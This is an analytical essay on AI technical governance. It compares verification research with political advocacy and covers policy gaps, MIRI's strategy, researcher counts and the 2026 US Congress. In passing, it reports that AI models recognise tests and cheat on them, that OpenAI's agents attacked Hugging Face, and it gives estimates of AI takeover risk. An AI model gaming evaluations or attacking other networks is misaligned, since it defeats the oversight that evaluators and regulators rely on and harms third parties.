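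The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is an example of an arms control promise that no one checks. The treaty has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union joined it while running a huge secret biological weapons programme.

Even so, the word "only" makes the premise too strong. A liability law can make companies more careful without advance monitoring, because victims can sue after the harm. Some duties, such as publishing a safety policy, are also easy to check. But neither exception covers the cases that worry Trager and MIRI most, because a company cannot pay for damage far larger than its assets, and a published policy doesn't show what its data centres are doing.

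### The tools that policy documents assumed

Some of the evidence that tools are missing comes from *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024), which compared five policy documents with the technology of the time: the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order, the earlier US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and two sets of Chinese rules, on recommendation algorithms and on synthetic media. The table sets the paper's main findings beside the developments described in earlier sections.

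| What the documents expected | The gap in 2024 | Change by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report large training runs (EU, US) | Nobody could verify whether someone was training a large model | Narrower on paper: researchers have detailed designs and have tested some parts, but regulators still rely on companies' figures |
| Developers test for serious risks (EU, US) | For many risks no test existed, and the existing tests were of doubtful accuracy | Partly narrower: some outsiders have much better access, but models recognise tests and cheat |
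| People can identify synthetic content (US) | Detectors struggled with unmarked content | Partly narrower: image watermarks could meet a proper test, but text watermarks are easy to weaken |
| Developers protect model weights (US) | Leaks were hard to prevent, and ideas such as self-destructing models were at an early stage | Slightly narrower: filtered training data makes published models harder to misuse, but does not prevent theft |
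| AI systems protect personal data (US, China) | Attackers could extract personal information from language models | Little change: removing knowledge from a trained model is still unreliable |
| Training data is checked for bias (EU) | There was no agreed way to define fairness | Little change: the choice is partly political, and most of the EU's technical standards are unfinished |

A gap can also close because the demand disappears. The federal reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the executive order, and the EU gave itself more time by postponing its duties on high-risk systems.

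One of the Chinese requirements depends on alignment research. Services that recommend content must promote "mainstream values" and stop the spread of "negative information". Reuel and colleagues observe that training methods can push a model towards chosen values but cannot guarantee that it always follows them. A better inspection tool would not give a regulator that guarantee.

Five documents are a small sample, and one of them, the Blueprint, was never binding. The paper also recommends expanding its authors' own field. But anyone can compare the legal texts with the technology, and the paper makes a convincing case that governments wrote rules before the tools to implement them existed.

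### Starting before governments ask

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), the computer scientist Andrew Critch argued for early work on "governance demands", which he defined as social and political pressure for AI to have, or avoid, certain effects on society, such as "AI technology should be fair". He thought researchers could anticipate these demands, make them legitimate and eventually meet them.

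Critch called a demand "legitimate" if people expect it to become a legal or professional standard. Legislators seldom pass a requirement that looks technically impossible. Companies can plausibly say that nobody could comply if the necessary algorithms are ten years of research away, but that excuse is weaker if they are one year away, and weaker still if a company meets the demand voluntarily. Critch insisted that researchers must not exaggerate how complete their solutions are, because that would undermine the trust the approach depends on.

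He considered this the most important work a computer scientist could do to prevent AI from causing a disaster on the scale of human extinction. He thought alignment research usually deals with one person and one AI system, while the greater dangers come from many people and systems acting at once. He scored research areas by how much they might help, giving 1 out of 10 to preference learning, in which a system learns what a person wants, and 8 each to accountability and interpretability. He called the scores "entirely subjective".

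The EU required watermarking of AI-generated content before anyone had a robust method, but only as far as technically feasible. Lawmakers can therefore require something before the tools for it exist, though perhaps only weakly.

MIRI offers a second reason to start early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that even people who see no need to halt AI development should want the world to be able to halt it. Similarly, MIRI's June 2026 newsletter quotes Anthropic as saying that the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development would be good for the world.

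New chips take years to build, whereas Cankaya's network taps might take months. Harack and colleagues thought data-centre checks needed five years of work. They also say that research done now can make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to each side's security.

Critch was thinking of demands that would arise over 10 to 30 years. Many people now expect very powerful AI much sooner. In a poll in late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. A shorter timetable makes starting more urgent but slow projects less useful, because a secure chip that arrives in 2034 cannot help with a crisis in 2029. This strengthens the case for equipment that engineers can add to existing data centres.

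### Who would build the tools

*Techies Wanted*, an essay that encourages people with technical training to work on AI policy, describes proposals that leave difficult technical details for others to work out. For example, Biden's executive order told agencies to create guidance for evaluating dangerous capabilities, but it was unclear what the guidance should contain. The essay also gives a second-hand account of an influential policymaker who came to favour restrictions on publishing some models' weights after learning that fine-tuning a model takes a small fraction of the compute used to train it.

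Reuel and colleagues give a better-documented example from aviation. Engineers at the American regulator did not fully understand the flight-control software later implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes. The regulator wrongly treated the software as low-risk, so it did not examine it more closely. Pressure from industry and a lack of resources also contributed. Reuel and colleagues also cite American data from 2017, in which less than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65 per cent went to companies. The data predate the recent hiring of technical staff by bodies such as UK AISI.

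Some of the work requires less political skill than people assume. For example, if a government restricted the publication of model weights, outside researchers would lose a way to study models. Engineers could build a platform that lets these researchers run experiments without downloading the weights. *Techies Wanted* recommends such projects because they reduce the drawbacks of a policy and so make it easier to adopt.

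### Why MIRI turned away from alignment

MIRI reached technical governance by a different argument. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided this assumption was wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation had turned to alignment. In 2017 it began a large new research programme, which by the end of 2020 had "largely failed", in the words of Nate Soares, then MIRI's director.

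In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and they had learned from the reaction to ChatGPT that politicians and the public were more willing to discuss extinction than expected. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described the organisation as relatively more hopeful about international agreements that would stop frontier development for a very long time. By the end of that year, MIRI (2024) considered a catastrophe on the scale of extinction "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend frontier research. Alignment is now a fairly small part of its work.

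Trager's argument applies even if alignment research succeeds, because competitors may use the gains in safety to develop AI faster, whereas MIRI's applies if alignment research fails. Someone who is optimistic about alignment and rejects MIRI's argument could therefore still support technical governance for Trager's reason.

One MIRI staff member publicly disagreed with the change and wanted the organisation to keep a substantial research programme but direct more of it towards helping regulators, for instance by working out which measurements a safety standard should use. MIRI's Technical Governance Team has since partly met that wish.

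### Whether governance only buys time

MIRI accepts the objection that a halt makes no AI system safer. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of a halt, and says that gaining enough understanding to resume safely might take decades. Soares and Yudkowsky would not attempt alignment at humanity's present level of ability. They would first make people more intelligent, perhaps by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to those people.

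Gaining time is still worthwhile if alignment researchers use it, and according to MIRI, lack of time is their main difficulty. Governance can also address dangers that alignment does not. A perfectly aligned model does what its developer or user intends, even if that person wants to make a biological weapon or entrench a dictatorship. But the critics are right that a halt would achieve little if alignment research stopped too. Anyone designing a halt would have to decide which experiments on powerful models may continue and how inspectors could distinguish them from forbidden work.

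### Whether a willing developer needs outside checks

Some alignment researchers have a more cooperative developer in mind. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* considers "rushed reasonable developers", who care about safety but are short of time. Researchers can help them by finding safety measures that reduce usefulness only slightly. In this model, progress in capabilities can even make it easier to prioritize safety. If each improvement in usefulness is worth less than the last, a developer whose AI is already very useful loses less by giving up some usefulness for safety.

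A willing developer will probably adopt cheap safety measures without a regulator, but it may still refuse to bear the cost of expensive ones alone, which was Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge. Willing developers also make mistakes, as Anthropic did when its own search missed a security incident. Outside checks also help a careful company, because customers, regulators and rivals cannot otherwise distinguish it from one that merely claims to be careful.

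### Competition for the same researchers

One reader of MIRI's announcement predicted that the organisation would gain little political influence but would "succeed at dissuading people from doing technical research". The worry is reasonable, because technical governance and alignment research are both small fields that need people who can design tests of advanced models. A researcher who spends a year on an evaluation for regulators has a year less to work on new alignment methods.

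The competition is less direct for other kinds of work. Compute governance needs chip designers, cryptographers and network engineers, few of whom would otherwise be working on alignment. Where the skills overlap, some results, such as those from interpretability research, are useful to both fields. The two fields still compete for donors' money. If governance research has fewer people, its next recruit may find easier problems, which would be a reason to move a few alignment researchers across but not most of them. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers have moved.

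### When AI systems do alignment research

AI systems now do some of the research themselves. In September Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this figure, and people still supervise the work. The figure covers all AI research, so it does not show how much alignment research Claude leads. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results from an outside test, in which agents worked on questions from two unpublished studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the studies rejected both results.

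If this continues, people who can run alignment experiments will become less scarce, and those who can judge the results will become more valuable. AI systems can also do some governance work, such as writing monitoring software and drafting tests for a standard, so automating alignment research doesn't necessarily mean that human researchers should move to governance. But AI systems are less able to speed up the manufacture of a new chip, and they cannot make a Chinese inspector trust an American one.

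Automated research also worsens some of the earlier problems. In the two-company example, many safety discoveries would reduce *h* quickly, and the companies could use them all to improve performance until they reached some limit. A company also has to decide how to divide its automated researchers between safety and making models more capable, and outsiders cannot currently check that choice. Outsiders would also have to trust the machines' conclusions, a problem METR already faced when AI agents helped it investigate OpenAI.

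### Which premises carry the most weight

The claim that tools are missing is the best supported, and few people would dispute that building them takes technical skill. The claim about competition only has to be true some of the time, because a check is worth having even if most developers would behave well without it.

The argument depends most on whether checking is needed and how long the tools take to build. If liability and bad publicity were enough to keep developers careful, most of the verification research described above would be unnecessary. These pressures are probably enough for ordinary harms, but not for a disaster that would bankrupt the company responsible or for a secret state programme.

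The case for starting now is much stronger for tamper-resistant chips, and for equipment that two hostile governments must both examine before they trust it, than for the field as a whole. These tools cannot be built within months of a new law. Some software may be quick enough to build that it would be better to wait, because engineers would then know exactly what the law required.

None of the five premises establishes that governments would use the tools once they had them.

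## Whether the shortage is of research or of political will

Governments often leave workable safety measures unused. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. The White House's AI Action Plan mentioned such screening in 2025, but a year later the United States still did not require it. Some people in AI governance conclude that their field has enough research for now and should put more of its money and staff into persuading policymakers.

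The strongest case that the shortage is of political will is that research reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, and companies and governments have not adopted several measures that need no further study. Few people work on changing this, so an extra advocate achieves more than an extra researcher. If very powerful AI could arrive within a few years, findings that take ten years to reach legislators will come too late. AI systems may also take over much of the research, but they are unlikely to do the slow work of getting people to agree.

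### One count of researchers and advocates

Jason Green-Lowe made this argument in 2025 in a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*. He was executive director of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), which lobbied Congress for strong AI safety laws. He estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance and 55.75 full-time advocates, about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

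Green-Lowe counted people by reading the websites of relevant organisations and some LinkedIn profiles. He classed people with titles such as "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and those with titles such as "communications director" as advocates. He split managers' time where necessary and divided support staff in proportion. He left out alignment researchers, government employees, most professors and anyone who opposed all coordinated governance of AI.

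The count is rough. Green-Lowe made snap judgements about who worked on AI governance, and he did not publish his list, though he offered to show it to some people who asked. He excluded 64 research positions at three groups that he treated as British. Including them would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 4.8. He also excluded CAIP's own ten staff because he expected them to lose their jobs soon, and counting them all as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1. When he made a generous allowance for the advocacy that researchers do themselves, he still got almost three to one.

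Green-Lowe thinks the ratio of researchers to advocates is backwards because governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. He compares researchers to surveyors. One surveyor is very useful to 1,000 builders, but a lone builder with five surveyors would get more houses built if one of the surveyors learned carpentry. He adds that much governance research is too abstract to help advocates, and that most of it does not discuss any particular law.

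A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose progress is proportional to the number of advocates times the number of researchers, so that both matter equally. Moving ten people from research to advocacy would then increase progress by about 12 per cent, and an even split would be best.

But the calculation assumes that people can swap jobs and that all research is alike. A cryptographer testing a network tap may be a poor lobbyist, and may be the only person who can finish the test. Green-Lowe counted governance researchers of every kind, so his ratio does not show that too many people are building technical tools. The group building tools for treaties seems to be very small. Cankaya reported in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* that about 40 people attended the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties.

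### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

CAIP's staff held more than 400 meetings with congressional aides in two years, and three offices accepted their edits to draft bills. They also wrote a model law that would license AI developers and have independent auditors evaluate their models. CAIP ran out of money in 2025 and closed.

Green-Lowe blames AI safety funders, who he says mostly employ academic researchers and evaluate grants too informally. A former colleague gave a more mixed account, saying that CAIP had hired too quickly, lacked technical expertise and lost two founding members early. The colleague added that some funders feared clumsy advocates would make AI a partisan issue or help pass a flawed law. The colleague thought funders had set too high a standard, but conceded that nobody really knows how much CAIP achieved.

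The closure is therefore weak evidence that funders undervalue advocacy in general. The colleague's estimate that advocacy receives less than 3 per cent of AI safety funding is more relevant, although it doesn't show how much good more money would do.

### The July 2026 essay

The head of CeSIA, a French think tank, renewed the argument in July 2026 with *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. The author measures political will by how many policymakers know that serious people see a danger, how many are convinced of it, and how many will push for safety at some cost to themselves. By the author's count, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control over AI, but only about three were in the last group.

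The author declares an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy the essay recommends, and asks readers to discount the argument accordingly. The same discount applies to researchers' calls for more research. The essay's figure of about 3.6 researchers per advocate in the United States matches Green-Lowe's count, so it is probably not an independent estimate. The author would prefer a ratio of one to one, or even three advocates per researcher.

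The author and colleagues searched 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI to show how rarely people raise the gravest risks. "Cyber" appeared in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. The search matched exact strings, so it missed submissions that described the same dangers in other words. A reader later pointed out that about 7 per cent raised concerns about losing control of AI. The author added this figure but maintained that only about ten submissions described a threat to humanity's existence or to its control over its future.

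A risk's absence from a submission is also poor evidence that the writers are unaware of it. The essay itself describes about ten organisations that took catastrophic risk seriously in private but named no risks in a joint submission to an international consultation, because they feared that officials would dismiss it. The author calls this self-censorship, and it may well be a mistake, but it means the survey measures what people were willing to write as well as what they believed.

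The essay's evidence about unused practices is stronger. SaferAI, which rates how well developers manage risk, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices in the industry would score 59 per cent. Even the leading developer could gain 24 points by copying its rivals, without any new research. The remaining 41 points would require better practices than any developer now uses, and the scores do not show whether developers lack the methods or the will.

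The author also cites Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who tried to quantify the effect of political will. He tentatively estimated a 45 per cent risk of an AI takeover if the world makes roughly its present effort, and 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with real enforcement. He later raised the second figure to about 19 per cent. These are one person's conditional guesses, and they do not isolate the effect of political will, because rival states could hardly enforce such an agreement without tools to check compliance.

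### How advocacy can fail

A bad campaign can do harm, while a bad research paper usually just wastes effort. Some critics say advocacy did harm in the case of President Biden's executive order on AI. Safety advocates had taken their ideas to his administration, and Republicans then came to oppose measures that had been fairly neutral. Green-Lowe partly agrees. He thinks it was careless to push for an order that only one party supported, and he wants advocates to insist on sponsors from both. This risk is a reason to advocate more carefully, and perhaps for funders to be selective, but not much of a reason to prefer research.

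Another danger is that advocates raise the alarm without a workable proposal. The essay discusses Richard Ngo's warning that alarmed people may then do something harmful, such as found another company to race the existing ones. It argues in response that advocates now have clear requests, including enforcement of the EU's code of practice. But parts of that code, such as the duty to promote a healthy risk culture, still have no definite test.

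Green-Lowe's complaint about "orphaned" policies also supports this reply to his argument. He lists good ideas that have no political champion and that nobody has worked out in detail. An advocate can champion an idea, but someone still has to write the definitions, estimate the costs and close the loopholes. That work is policy development, and it needs technical researchers where a definition depends on how AI systems work. The July essay calls for some of the same research, including risk thresholds that regulators can apply and a shared library of safety tools any company could adopt cheaply.

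Research can also create political will. The essay's author shows policymakers an experiment on misbehaving AI agents in every presentation, and considers it the best available demonstration of the danger. A larger example came soon after the essay appeared, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun said concern grew when new reports showed that the incident was much worse than people had thought. Those reports included METR's investigation, which depended on people who could reconstruct what hundreds of agents had done.

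The essay had predicted that a warning of this kind would probably not convince enough policymakers, but that prediction is now partly out of date. According to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill by September, prompted largely by the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon. Coxon's public warning was closer to advocacy than to research. Neither research nor advocacy fully explains the change in mood, and both might have had much less effect without the incidents.

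### What officials say about verification

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, has made the clearest statement by an official adviser that verification is holding back an agreement. In September 2026 he compared AI with the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War and said of China that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Researchers building verification tools are trying to solve this problem.

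But Sacks had other reasons to oppose an agreement. He said that China had already rejected a slowdown. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic" and said that developers should make their own products safe. A working verification system would remove only one of his objections, that an agreement was impossible to check, but it would make his position harder to defend.

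Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models* attributes a similar view of verification to the US government but names no official, so it adds little. The UN's scientific advisers are a better source on the state of the technology, though they do not negotiate for any country. In *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), they judged that interpretability methods could not yet reliably verify a frontier system's inner workings to other parties, and that checking the use of computing power was among the most promising alternatives.

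Before the September summit, a social media account linked to Chinese state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked on its own companies. Engineers cannot meet that condition by themselves, because it requires American rules that bind American companies.

The president's willingness to cooperate is also in doubt. In September, 17 Democratic senators urged Trump to seek an agreement with China on testing advanced AI and to consider a mutual pause, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). The two governments agreed to a dialogue, but The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported in early October that Trump had rejected calls for cooperation. Governments can also make promises without a way to check them, as Trump and Xi did over human control of military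 AI. The lack of tools for checking matters most when a promise is so burdensome that a government would be tempted to break it.

Nuclear history gives some support to each side. Tim Fist, in Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties*, cites the seismic monitoring behind the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as a technology that made an agreement possible. Countries negotiated that treaty in 1996, partly because they had become much better at detecting underground tests. But politics kept it from becoming binding. The US Senate rejected it three years later, and it has still not entered into force.

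War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* adds that solving one verification problem can make another worse. For instance, better analysis of monitoring data helps inspectors catch cheats but also helps them work out secrets they were not meant to learn. Domestic opponents can then point to any remaining uncertainty and demand still more inspections. The essay considers a more modest bargain, in which each country declares its largest training runs and accepts monitoring of them but faces no limit on their size. But a country that expected a lasting advantage from being first would still have little reason to accept it.

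### What blocks each measure

The two sides often have different measures in mind. The table sorts some of those discussed so far by what is missing.

| Measure | State of the tool | State of the mandate | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting serious AI incidents | Companies can already do it, though the definition of an incident needs work | Required in California, but not by federal law | Mandate |
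| Screening DNA orders | Usable now | Not required in the United States as of July 2026 | Mandate |
| Outside audits of frontier developers | Few qualified evaluators, and models may recognise tests | Voluntary White House accord | Both |
| Location checks on exported chips | Demonstrated, but largely untested against smugglers | Proposed in the US defence bill | Mandate first, then testing |
| Watermarks in AI-generated text | Easy to weaken | Required in the EU as far as technically feasible | Tool |
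| A training limit between rival states | Detailed designs and tests of some parts | No agreement | Both |

Advocates are right about the first two rows. Another study of incident reporting might improve the definition of an incident, but a legislature could start by requiring reports of serious cases that nobody disputes, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's network. The lack of a domestic mandate can also delay international work, including the planned US–China incident channel.

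For text watermarks, the shortage is of research. The EU has already passed a law, and lobbying for a stricter one would not help, because watermarks do not survive rewording and companies could not comply.

The dispute is hardest to settle over a training limit between rival states. The July essay argues that basic verification methods are good enough to get started. This is reasonable for a first agreement to declare large training runs or let inspectors see some records. It is too optimistic for a limit that the United States and China would rely on for their security, since nobody has built the full system and a secret data centre could evade it. Even with a finished system, both governments would still have to want the limit. Engineers can work on the system while advocates build support for the limit.

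The main obstacle to a measure can also change. If Congress required outside audits, the main obstacle would immediately become the shortage of competent auditors and valid tests. The best mix of advocacy and research therefore changes whenever either succeeds, so a fixed ratio of researchers to advocates is a poor target.

### What the new Congress changes

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and concern about AI played some part. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* puts the figure at 65 per cent among Democrats and 39 per cent among Republicans. Because the question combined AI with data centres, these figures could include people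 worried mainly about their electricity bills.

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the Democrats at 56 of 100 senators and at least 250 of 435 representatives. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. To override a presidential veto, it would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks overcoming a filibuster is probably achievable for an AI bill, but overriding a veto would be very hard, at least for a bill strong enough to be useful.

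Congress can act without overriding a veto. Wiblin suggests passing measures both parties already like, attaching others to bills the president would find hard to veto, questioning nominees and holding hearings. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts hearings and demands for documents from early 2027. House Democrats have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

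This makes ready-to-use research more valuable. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed enforceable safety standards developed by NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Incident reporting could start quickly, but the standards would need tests that distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and Europe's experience suggests that writing the standards could take years. A researcher with a tested audit procedure in early 2027 could influence the law, but by 2030 researchers might have to work within whatever Congress had chosen.

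Hearings also need technical preparation. Wiblin wants companies to say under oath which models they are training, how much compute they are using, and what experiments support OpenAI's claim that a new model design remains easy to monitor. A senator can ask these questions without much expertise, but to spot an evasive answer about compute, her staff would have to know whether the figure included reinforcement learning and abandoned runs.

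The new Congress is less help to slow projects. A tamper-resistant chip that takes five years to develop will not be ready before this Congress ends in January 2029. Legislators could still fund its development, and Wiblin lists money for the government's AI testing body as an obvious item for a budget deal. For long projects, advocating for research funding may now be the most useful thing a researcher can do.

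Wiblin expects only another shocking event would produce enough votes to override a veto, or change Trump's mind. He wants people to draft excellent legislation before that happens, because politicians may suddenly be 10 or 100 times more willing to act afterwards. He also predicts that the typical legislator in those debates will know less about AI than those involved today, and that campaigners will rally around a slogan such as "ban superintelligence".

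If he is right, a draft that is ready when the crisis comes could become law with little scrutiny, along with any mistakes in it. A ban would have to define what developers may not build in terms an inspector could apply before the system existed. A compute limit would be the easiest to write, but it would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. The draft would need technical review well before the crisis, preferably by opponents as well as supporters.

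For the next two years, the president's veto also affects which research is useful. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the veto creates an opening for light regulation that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. Supporters of stricter rules may be disappointed, but they too have reason to want the same technical work, because a cheap and accurate test makes it easier to write a rule that burdens few companies and still catches the dangerous ones.
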